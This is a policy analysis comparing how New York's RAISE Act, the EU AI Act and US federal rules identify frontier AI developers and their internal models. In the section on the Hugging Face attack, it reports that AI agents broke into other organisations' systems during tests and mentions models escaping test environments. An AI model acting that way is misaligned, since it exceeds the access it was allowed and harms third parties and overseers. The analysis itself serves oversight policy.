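MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that New York added registration requirements to its RAISE Act through an amending bill, S 8828, which also created an office to handle the filings. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and the amending bill, which she had negotiated with lawmakers, on 27 March 2026. Accounts of the Act written in 2025 may therefore omit the registration requirements. The New York State Senate now publishes the Act as sections 1420 to 1429 of the General Business Law, with registration in section 1428.

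### What a developer must file

Section 1428 bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The Act uses "deploy" only for making a model available to third parties, but "operate" also covers running a model for the company's own staff. A company with no product on sale can therefore need a statement.

The codified text, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, requires the statement to identify:

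- the developer and every name under which it does business;
- its principal address and each office it has in New York;
- its main owners, meaning anyone with at least 5 per cent of a private company (now or in the past five years) or at least 50 per cent of a publicly traded one;
- three contacts, to receive inquiries from the office and other government bodies.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the frontier model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. It must also pay a share of the cost of administering the Act.

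The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, receives these statements. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. The National Law Review says the Department has told large developers to register by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. They must set up access to the portal and confirm that the person filing has authority to act for the company.

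DIGIT is new and probably still small. WRFA, a local radio station, reported in September 2026 that the office had just made its first full-time appointment, naming Marc Gilman deputy director for the RAISE Act. Other Department staff were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were due to join DIGIT in the following weeks and months.

### The price of staying off the register

After giving a company notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine it 1,000 dollars for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. It can also recover any unpaid share of the costs. A full year of fines would total 365,000 dollars, less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for even the smallest company covered. The federal bill S.2938 would fine companies at least a thousand times as much per day for refusing to take part in its programme.

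The state Attorney General can seek much larger penalties. The amended Act, as published by the New York State Legislature, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large frontier developer fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires. A disclosure statement seems to be such a document, although section 1428 refers to filing it rather than transmitting it.

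The provision on daily fines applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. A court would probably take it to mean a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, but a company contesting a fine would likely point to the missing definition.

It is unclear how the state will pursue companies that do not register. The Paypers and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) report that a spokesperson declined to give details. On 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes names Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, as the unit's incoming leader. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes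 First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the Attorney General's office has encouraged AI industry workers to send it complaints, so an employee could tell the unit about a company that DIGIT does not know exists.

DIGIT must also publish the list of developers that have filed, leaving out their contacts. Competitors, journalists and former employees can then see which developers are missing. Officials elsewhere can use the list too. A federal department, for example, could start with it when deciding which companies to write to.

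### Companies without their systems

The register gives DIGIT a company's name and a person to contact, but the company does not have to list the models it has built. Suppose a developer files its statement in December 2026. In March 2027 it finishes training an internal model with 3 × 10^26 operations and gives it to its research department. The company's name, addresses, owners and contacts have not changed, so it need not file again until December 2028. If it sold the model before then, it would have to renew the statement, but it still would not have to name the model. DIGIT might learn of the model earlier from the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk that large developers must send.

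DIGIT may be able to close this gap without a new statute. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and section 1429 lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. On a generous reading, DIGIT could ask on its form for every frontier model the company has trained, including those it uses only internally. A developer might reply that section 1428 lists only items about the company, and that the legislature would have mentioned models if it had wanted them included. This argument is weaker under section 1429, whose examples are expressly not exhaustive.

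Confidentiality is a more practical obstacle. The Act exempts incident reports and assessments of internal-use risk from the state's public records law, but not disclosure statements. A developer that listed its unreleased models on the registration form would have to rely on the general exceptions in the records law to keep them secret. DIGIT would meet less resistance if it asked for the list through the existing confidential channel for quarterly summaries.

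### The connection to New York

The Act covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Act as covering developers that make their models available in New York, which is narrower than the text. For example, a model used only by a company's own analysts in Manhattan operates at least partly in the state, even though it is not available to anyone else.

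The Act is harder to apply when a model's servers and users are in different places. If a company runs an internal model on servers in Texas for engineers in California, the model has no connection to New York, even if the company has a sales office there. If one engineer then moves to Manhattan and keeps using the model, it is unclear whether the model begins to operate partly in New York, because the Act does not specify whether a model operates where its servers are or where its users are.

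Because the scope clause applies to models rather than companies, it matters even for developers that certainly have to register. A developer that sells a chatbot in New York must register because of the chatbot, but it can argue that its research model in Texas is outside the Act and leave that model out of everything it sends to DIGIT.

The register can also lose track of a model after a sale. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model, so a company of any size that buys a finished model outright and runs it unchanged need not register. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only use, license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers either. Leaving those companies off the register is harmless if the original developer is still registered and still has the model. After an outright sale, however, the register would list the seller while the buyer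 had the weights.

### Revenue as the test of size

The register covers only *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any source counts, so a bank or drug company that earns billions and trains one frontier model for its own use is a large frontier developer. It can't avoid the duty by putting the model in a subsidiary.

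A revenue threshold works badly for new developers, because money from investors isn't revenue. A laboratory could raise four billion dollars, spend it on training and sell nothing, and it would stay off New York's register. As a frontier developer, it would still have to publish a report when it deployed a model to others and notify the state of critical safety incidents. If it kept its models to itself and had no such incident, it would not have to tell the state anything. A backer's revenue would count only if the backer controlled the laboratory, so a rich company's minority stake might not put the laboratory on the register.

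The test also lags behind growth. A developer with revenue of $100 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2029.

The legislature's original test would have covered the laboratory. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* described a law for companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test. This change narrowed the group with the additional duties.

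A later bill would again use spending to determine which developers the law covers. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that the RAISE Act 2.0 would extend the law to any developer that had spent more than a billion dollars on its models over three years. The bill would also make the Attorney General's penalties daily and require a senior officer to certify the company's filings.

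### California and Illinois

Kwon and Casper write that SB 53 has no equivalent to New York's registration requirement and assumes that officials themselves will identify the covered developers. Large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks and send summaries of their internal-use assessments to California, so officials could compile a list of the companies that comply.

New York imposes the same two duties, so its register adds only a single official list, the names of the owners and a contact for each company. A company willing to avoid registering would presumably also fail to publish a framework, and either state could penalise it for that alone.

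Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes it as similar to California's law, with independent audits added. Its summary doesn't mention a register, but is too brief to rule one out.

### Choosing developers by what they spend

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a frontier AI law should apply to companies based on the companies' own characteristics, regardless of the properties of any one model. Regulators can approve new drugs product by product because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. But a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's own processes fail, so much of banking law applies to the bank as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers resemble banks in this respect, since a fault in one internal system can spread to others and a thief can steal a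 training method as well as a model.

Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than a billion dollars on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The threshold could instead use spending on compute alone. They expect either spending test to need updating less often than one based on models, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their products. They estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies.

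A spending test would remove several difficulties with counting operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should count a failed training run twice when it restarts from a saved copy, and whether it should count the compute used to generate artificial training data. Under a spending test, all of this would count because the developer pays for it. A spending test also gives a company no reason to avoid testing its models for dangerous abilities, because the results cannot change whether the law applies.

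The greatest advantage of a spending threshold for a register is that officials could establish that a company is covered without knowing about any of its models, because spending on this scale leaves records with accountants, investors and suppliers. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would also have to register, and the words "plans to spend" could require it to do so before it had finished training anything.

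The sample clause would leave some disputes about coverage. It counts only work aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks with something like human adaptability. A trading firm could say that its model only predicts prices, and officials would have to examine the model to check. The clause also has no rule on affiliates, so two sister companies could spend 600 million dollars each and both stay below the threshold. Like New York's register, a spending test identifies developers but not their systems.

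A billion dollars a year is also far more than a developer needs to train a frontier model. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs two dollars an hour to rent, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about 139 million dollars. The table applies four size tests separately to hypothetical developers, each of which has paid for one such run and has a connection to New York.

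| Invented developer | Revenue over $500 million (RAISE Act) | Over $100 million on training compute (2025 bill) | Over $1 billion in three years (RAISE Act 2.0) | Over $1 billion in a year (Ball and Ramakrishnan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company: revenue $20 billion, AI spending $8 billion a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trading firm: revenue $6 billion, AI spending $250 million a year | Yes | Yes | No | No |
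| Well-funded laboratory: revenue $40 million, AI spending $1.5 billion a year | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lean laboratory: revenue $40 million, AI spending $250 million a year | No | Yes | No | No |

The RAISE Act 2.0 would add its spending test to the current revenue test, and together they would cover all of the four developers except the lean laboratory. The test that New York dropped would have covered all four.

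Ball and Ramakrishnan want a high threshold because it spares start-ups and lets a government with few experts concentrate on the largest developers. Those are good reasons to limit audits, safety frameworks and risk assessments to big companies, but they are much weaker reasons to limit a form that asks for names, addresses and owners. A law could therefore require any developer that has spent 100 million dollars on training compute to register, and reserve the heavier duties for developers above a higher threshold.

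## Notifying each model under the EU AI Act

Officials can use New York's register to find out which companies to write to. The EU AI Act also requires companies to report individual models, but only those in its top class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 51 defines that class, and Article 52 sets out how the European Commission learns which models belong to it. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine providers only on 2 August 2026. A provider that sent no notice in the first year therefore faced no immediate risk of a fine.

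Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. The European Commission's answers to common questions list evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. These duties give a provider that is unsure whether its model belongs in the class a reason to decide that it doesn't.

### When the two weeks begin

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the capability condition is met "or it becomes known that it will be met".

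A provider may also have to notify the Commission about a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because the duty depends on capabilities. But the provider would first have to conclude that its model was as good as the best in the world, and the Commission would struggle to show that the provider should have realized this. Compute is easier to prove, because a company has to budget for it.

The budget is also why notice can fall due before training ends. Recital 112, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, explains that a developer allocates computing resources before it trains a large model, so it can know in advance that the model will pass the threshold. The Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025, and BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* notes that they help developers estimate training compute. A developer can make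 that estimate from its plans as well as its records.

The invented model's first training run uses 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose managers approve the run on 1 March, and it starts on 1 April and uses compute at a steady rate for 90 days. The company knows from 1 March that the model will pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the notice is due by 15 March, before training starts. The model passes the threshold after 50 days, on 21 May. If the two weeks ran only from that date, the notice would be due on 4 June.

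This early deadline depends on what the company knew, and the evidence for that is in its own files. Suppose managers approve a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then extend it to 1.2 × 10^25 because they like the early results. The two weeks begin when they approve the extension. A company that approved its training in small instalments could claim it never knew the total until training reached it. To challenge that claim, the Commission would need budgets, chip reservations and internal emails. A drafter who copies the EU rule should therefore also require developers to keep a dated record of the compute they plan to use.

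The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For a model above the threshold, that presumably means the compute figure and the calculation behind it. Article 52 does not require the provider to describe the model's variants, the staff who can use it or the tools it can operate. Officials therefore learn from the notice that a large model is coming, but not what the company will be doing with it months later.

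### Contesting the classification

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that its model, despite the compute used to train it, exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A provider might argue this if, for example, an inefficient training run produced a mediocre model. If the provider does not substantiate the argument, the Commission must reject it, and the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

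The provider contests the classification in the notification itself, so it has to reveal the model to do so. This helps a regulator compile a list, because the Commission learns that the model exists even if the provider wins and avoids the heavier duties.

### Designating a model that nobody reported

If the Commission "becomes aware" of a model with systemic risks that no provider has notified, it can also designate the model under Article 52(1). Under Article 52(4), it can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. A provider with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and can ask again six months after a refusal.

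The Commission can use its designation power when a provider fails to notify it of a model, but it must first learn about the model some other way, such as from an employee, a news report or the results of an accident. Kwon and Casper found the same difficulty in the American bill S.2938, where it arises at an earlier stage of the procedure.

Even when the Commission has heard of an internal model, it may find designation hard to justify. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, benchmark results and the number of users. A purely internal model has no customers and usually no public benchmark results. The Commission would have to get the other facts from the developer, or from somebody who had worked there.

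### The Commission's list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and to keep it up to date. The article sets no date for the first edition and does not specify what an entry must contain. Publication must also respect the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets.

That exception matters most for unreleased models. A developer can plausibly claim that the name, size and even the existence of its next model are trade secrets, since competitors would like to know them. The Commission could then keep the notification unpublished. A journalist or foreign official who found no entry for a model could not tell whether the provider had failed to notify the Commission, had successfully contested the model's classification or had persuaded the Commission to keep the model confidential.

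The confidential record matters more for supervision than the public list. A law could make public each developer's name and the number of models it has notified, while keeping the details of models not yet on sale confidential. Outsiders could then at least compare that number with what they knew about the company.

### Whether a model needs to leave the company

Both the notice and the list depend on whether the Act's rules for models cover a model that its developer never releases. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, argues that they do not, though it accepts that other interpretations are possible. Its argument combines three of the Act's definitions. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available on the EU market for the first time. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used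 for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

Read literally, these definitions would also defeat the early notice that recital 112 describes. A model still in training is not yet on the market, so it would have no provider and nobody would have to report it. The notice rule makes sense only if it covers at least some models before release. But recital 112 says early notice helps the AI Office anticipate models coming to market, especially those whose weights the developer plans to publish. It therefore supports early notice for models headed to market, but does not settle whether a company must report a model it does not plan to release.

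A developer can therefore easily delay notification by training a model without deciding whether to release it, using it internally for eight months, and notifying the Commission only when it chooses a release date. Developers commonly use models before selling them. For example, OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

### Four routes to coverage

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes the most detailed argument for covering internal models. It identifies four possible ways to bring them under Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope. Apollo Research's summary of this memorandum, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), claims only that "a case can be made" for them.

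**Own use.** The Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service in the EU, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". A developer seems to do this when it gives its engineers in Dublin a coding agent built for internal work, because internal work is then the agent's intended purpose. This is the most natural of the four readings because it gives "own use" its ordinary meaning. The meaning of "in the Union" is less clear when the engineers are in Dublin and the servers are in Texas.

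**Placing on the market.** Article 3(10) covers the supply of a system or model for "use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. Pistillo notes that the Commission's guide to EU product rules interprets commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and that a 2023 EU regulation extends a similar phrase to use in a trader's own business. A company that supplies a model to its own staff for business purposes might then have placed it on the market. He admits that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the words. It would also leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, which the legislators chose to keep separate.

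The Act applies to deployers located in the EU, and a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. The definition does not exclude a company that uses a system it built itself. A foreign developer could therefore fall under the Act if its European staff use its system, wherever the system was built.

**Output used in the EU.** The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU. Pistillo imagines a developer that runs an automated research system abroad and sends the results to its researchers in Europe. No employee in Europe would need access to the system itself.

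The routes through deployers and output add less to the regulator's list than their breadth suggests, because they bring AI *systems* within the Act, while Articles 51 and 52 concern *models* and require the model's provider to notify the Commission. A company could be a deployer of an internal system in Paris without having to tell the Commission about the model inside it. Pistillo's argument therefore depends on recital 97 to connect the system to the duty to notify.

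### Recital 97 and the step from systems to models

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* sets out to separate models from systems for legal certainty. But under a later sentence, when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

Pistillo combines this with the own-use route. A company can do little with a model until engineers build it into a system. If giving that system to staff puts it into service, recital 97 treats the model inside it as being on the market, and the duties for models begin. The duties do not cover a model that remains in storage or that researchers only experiment with. Kwon and Casper rely on the same sentence of recital 97.

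Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but excluded any that contained a general-purpose model, a developer would have duties for an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but none for one built on its most powerful model. He thinks legislators are unlikely to have wanted this. He concedes that the Act's duties for general-purpose models are in some ways lighter than those for systems, which makes the result somewhat less strange.

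The main obstacle is another sentence in recital 97, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. It exempts providers from the duties for models when they use their own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect anyone's rights. The law firm Weil's page *Are You a GPAI Model Provider* concludes from this sentence and the Commission's guidelines that a model used purely internally is generally outside the Act.

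Pistillo draws the opposite conclusion from the same guidelines, because they give the use of a model for "internal processes" as an example of placing it on the market. This example supports him only if those processes don't have to meet the recital's conditions, and Weil's reading is safer. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) points out that the guidelines are not binding and leave important questions open, so they would not settle the matter.

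Weil's exception still has limits that could matter a great deal for AI companies. If an internal model writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot, the company may find it hard to deny that the model is essential to its product. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of the harm they could do. An official could argue from this that the exception for internal processes does not cover the most powerful models. The company would reply that an obligation is "relevant" only once the model is on the market.

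A developer could also object to relying on a recital at all. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a recital can help to explain a legal rule but can't override one. Pistillo uses this principle to reject a reading of recital 109 that would exempt more research models than Article 2 does. A developer could apply the same principle to his use of recital 97, because Article 2(1)(a) mentions general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. He answers that recital 97 explains what those words mean and so does not conflict with them.

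### The research exceptions

Even if internal use can count as placing a model on the market, a developer may argue that its use is research. Three provisions support this argument.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the developer places the model or system on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo sees no conflict with his reading, because he takes the exemption to cover only the period before any deployment, including internal deployment. On that view, it ends when staff begin to rely on the system, which seldom happens on a clear date. He does not settle which stages of training and refinement the exemption covers.

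The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that a model it never releases is always at that stage, and that an automated AI researcher is used for research. The wording more naturally describes research done on an unfinished model, such as testing a prototype, than research done by a finished one. Recital 97 supports that narrower interpretation by limiting the exclusion to models whose sole purpose before release is research, development or prototyping, but the article itself does not contain the word "sole".

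Article 2(6) comes closest to exempting research done by a model. It excludes models and systems that a company has "specifically developed" and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo emphasises "specifically" and "sole". A general-purpose model that a company also uses for customer support or legal work would meet neither condition. He also distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, as recital 25 does.

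To explain the difference, he borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as experiments under controlled conditions using less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to deceive in order to study deception, or a small model built to find out how neural networks work. It would not cover a system that improves the training of the company's next commercial model.

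The analogy is helpful but not decisive. Pistillo notes that the Large Hadron Collider is enormous yet plainly scientific, so scale is a doubtful test. Purpose is not much easier to apply, because a company's researchers may develop a new learning method as pure science and the company may then use it in its products. The EU's data protection law also defines scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. A developer would cite that definition instead of the one for chemicals.

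The table shows how Weil's and Pistillo's readings apply to four hypothetical models. Each took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and is used by staff in Dublin.

| Internal use | Weil's reading | Pistillo's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | Covered, because it affects individuals' rights | Covered |
| Checking every answer from a chatbot sold in the EU | Covered, because the service depends on it | Covered |
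| Writing and running the training code for the next model | Not covered, unless it is essential to a product | Covered |
| Serving only as the subject of experiments on deception | Not covered | Not covered |

The third row matters most for the regulator's list. It covers automated AI research, which is probably the most consequential internal use of a powerful model and is where the two readings differ.

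Andrš (2026) returned to the question in September, after the attack on Hugging Face, in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. OpenAI's technical report had disclosed that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Andrš argues that companies can't assume the Act excludes models they never release to the public. She also connects the issue to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves. The incident gave the debate a real example, but it did not change the wording that the lawyers disagree on.

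On balance, the case for coverage is good when European staff use a frontier model in their everyday work, and weak when nobody in the EU uses the model or its output. A developer could therefore weaken the case by denying its European offices access to the model. Even where the case is good, the developer is the first to decide whether the model is covered. If its lawyers accept Weil's reading, it sends no notice, and the Commission can't tell it apart from a developer that has no such model. A court can correct the lawyers only after somebody has discovered the model and brought the dispute before it.

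### The Commission's position after the Hugging Face attack

The Commission had to take a position on unreleased models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking skills. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information.

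The best-known statement of the Commission's view comes from Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026). Hardwareluxx attributes the view to a Commission representative speaking to Euronews, and Punto Informatico has a fuller version in Italian. According to the official, the Commission will not apply the rules while a company is testing a model, but the Act applies if the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

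This position is hard to derive from the Act. A model that breaks out of a test has not obviously been supplied to anyone "in the course of a commercial activity". Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx mentions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly. The Act's definition of systemic risk does mention effects on the EU market, but it describes the dangers the rules address, not the models they cover. Hardwareluxx reports that experts think the Act does not apply to these incidents, and Punto Informatico expects the Commission's broad interpretation to lead to legal disputes with the companies.

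An unnamed official's remark to a journalist is not binding, and this one was about testing, not about models that have passed their tests and are in use inside the company. Someone who accepts Pistillo's argument could agree with the official about testing and still say that the Act applies from the first day of internal deployment. But developers could also take the remark as a sign that the Commission will leave them alone until something goes wrong.

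The official's reading has a serious drawback for the regulator's list, because the Commission learns of a model only after it has done harm. This happened in the summer incidents. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that both companies had briefed the Commission, by which time the break-ins were over. The two-week notice is meant to reach the AI Office before a model is finished, but if the duty begins with an escape, the notice may arrive two weeks after the damage.

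It may also arrive much later, because a developer doesn't always know that its model has escaped. Anthropic found its three cases only by searching old records. If one of those intrusions had affected the EU market, the Act would have applied under the official's test before anyone at the company realised it. A model that stays within its limits would never appear on the list, even if thousands of copies were designing the company's next system.

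### Model Reports and frameworks in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models gives the Commission more detail than Article 52 does, but mostly about models that companies are bringing to market. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico. A company that signs the safety chapter produces two main documents. The first is a framework that describes in general terms how the company assesses and limits systemic risk. The second is a Model Report, which describes one model and the results of its risk assessment. The company gives this report to the AI Office in connection with placing that model on the market.

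A Model Report can reveal much about internal use. Measure 7.1, which Pistillo quotes, requires the signatory to explain how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The signatory must also describe the versions on the market or in use, and how their risks and safeguards differ. A careful report on a commercial chatbot could therefore disclose the helpful-only version that the company's researchers use.

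The report may also contain hints about other models. Measure 7.3 requires a high-level description of how the signatory plans to improve the model in the following six months, including any help from other AI models or systems. If a company wrote that an internal research agent would help improve its chatbot, the AI Office would know that the agent exists and could ask about it. But a high-level description need not give the agent's name, compute or permissions, and a company with no model on the market would not be writing a report.

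An internal model that will never reach the market gets no Model Report. The framework covers the company's general procedures, so the AI Office may learn that the company reviews internal systems without learning which systems it has. Under the Code, signatories must still assess systemic risks throughout a covered model's life, including before release, and may proceed with its development or use only if they judge the risks acceptable. But the AI Office has no report it can use to check whether they have done so for an internal model.

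The omission is awkward because the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and internal models are the ones companies are most likely to use for that research. Pistillo points out that if the Act covers internal models, signatories will have to test them for this ability. Signatories could close much of the gap without resolving the legal dispute by agreeing to attach to their frameworks a confidential list of every model above 10^25 FLOP in internal use, and to update it whenever they start using a new one.

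## Reporting models to the US federal government

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that keeps a model to itself can argue that the model is not on the market and send no notice. This argument did not apply in the United States for about a year, when officials could ask about models based on their training, whether or not they had been released. President Joe Biden introduced this approach in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023 and published two days later (Federal Register, 2023).

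### The survey and proposed rule of 2024

Section 4.2 of the order required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to develop them. The order used this term for large general-purpose models that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The Secretary also had to collect the location and total computing power of very large AI computing clusters from anyone who acquired, built or possessed one.

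An executive order gives instructions to federal agencies, so the department needed a statute to demand anything from a company. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, describes as a Cold War-era law for ensuring the nation's defence. The Act lets the president obtain information from "any person" where necessary or appropriate to administer it, and expressly covers studies of the industries that support national defence. Officials using the Act do not first have to prove that a company has trained a large model, so the circularity problem hardly limits their legal power.

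The department explained its reasoning in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register in September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Makers of aircraft, sensors and security software were building AI into their products, so the government wanted to know how many companies could supply such models, how reliable the models were and how well the companies protected them. This reasoning is plausible but a little stretched, because the department also wanted the results of tests for whether a model could copy itself. Those results matter to public safety at least as much as to military supply, and a company might have challenged the rule on that ground.

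The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had already sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Major developers and computing providers had answered by the time the proposed rule appeared, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. But the survey went only to companies the Bureau had identified. The proposed rule would have required any American person or organisation above the thresholds to email the Bureau, including those it didn't know about.

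The rule had two compute thresholds:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second for AI training, joined by networking faster than 300 gigabits a second.

If each chip has a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations per second, a cluster needs 100,000 chips to reach the second threshold. At 40 per cent of that maximum, those chips would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A company with half as many chips would need about 58 days and would not have to report its cluster, but it would still have to report the run.

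The rule had no revenue test, and it covered universities and research centres as well as businesses. The well-funded laboratory and the lean laboratory that New York's register misses would both have had to report. The Bureau still expected at most 15 companies to be above the thresholds, and estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if divided among 15 companies.

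### How the quarterly reports would have worked

Each quarter, a covered developer would have told the Bureau about any training run above the threshold that it had carried out or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the developer would have had 30 days to answer. The developer would have had 14 days to correct an answer the Bureau found incomplete, and seven days to clarify one if the Bureau asked. A developer with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. A company that had reported one large run would therefore have had to make a false statement to hide the next one, which is riskier than not replying.

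The six-month horizon gave early warning of runs that companies planned well ahead. If managers decided in March to start a run in September, the notice was due on 15 April. But a company that decided quickly could finish a run before the first notice was due. If managers approved a run on 20 April, started it on 1 May and finished it on 29 June, the notice was due on 15 July, and the Bureau might not have had full answers until the middle of August. Under the EU's two-week limit, the notice would have been due by 4 May.

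The proposed rule also counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, but it did not specify whether separate runs on the same model should be added together. The invented model, for example, passes 10^26 only if its initial training and reinforcement learning are combined. California and New York later settled the question in their definitions.

These reports would have included models kept in-house, because the duty to report began with the training run and did not depend on release. The Bureau would have learned less about what the company did with the model afterwards. It had to ask about training, the ownership and protection of the weights, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It was not required to ask about internal use, although it could have done so under a broad heading for safety, reliability and national security.

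President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. AGORA still listed the Commerce rule as a proposal in November 2024, and the revocation removed the instruction to finish it. The revocation did not repeal the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could send developers another mandatory survey without a new AI statute, as long as Congress keeps that Act in force.

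### The order of June 2026

Trump's own arrangement, set out in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is voluntary. He signed the order on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company gave it only to selected organisations.

Section 3 told agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

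- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

Under the order, the period for government access runs back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release. If a company planned to give a model to banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 2 August. News accounts often describe this as access before public release.

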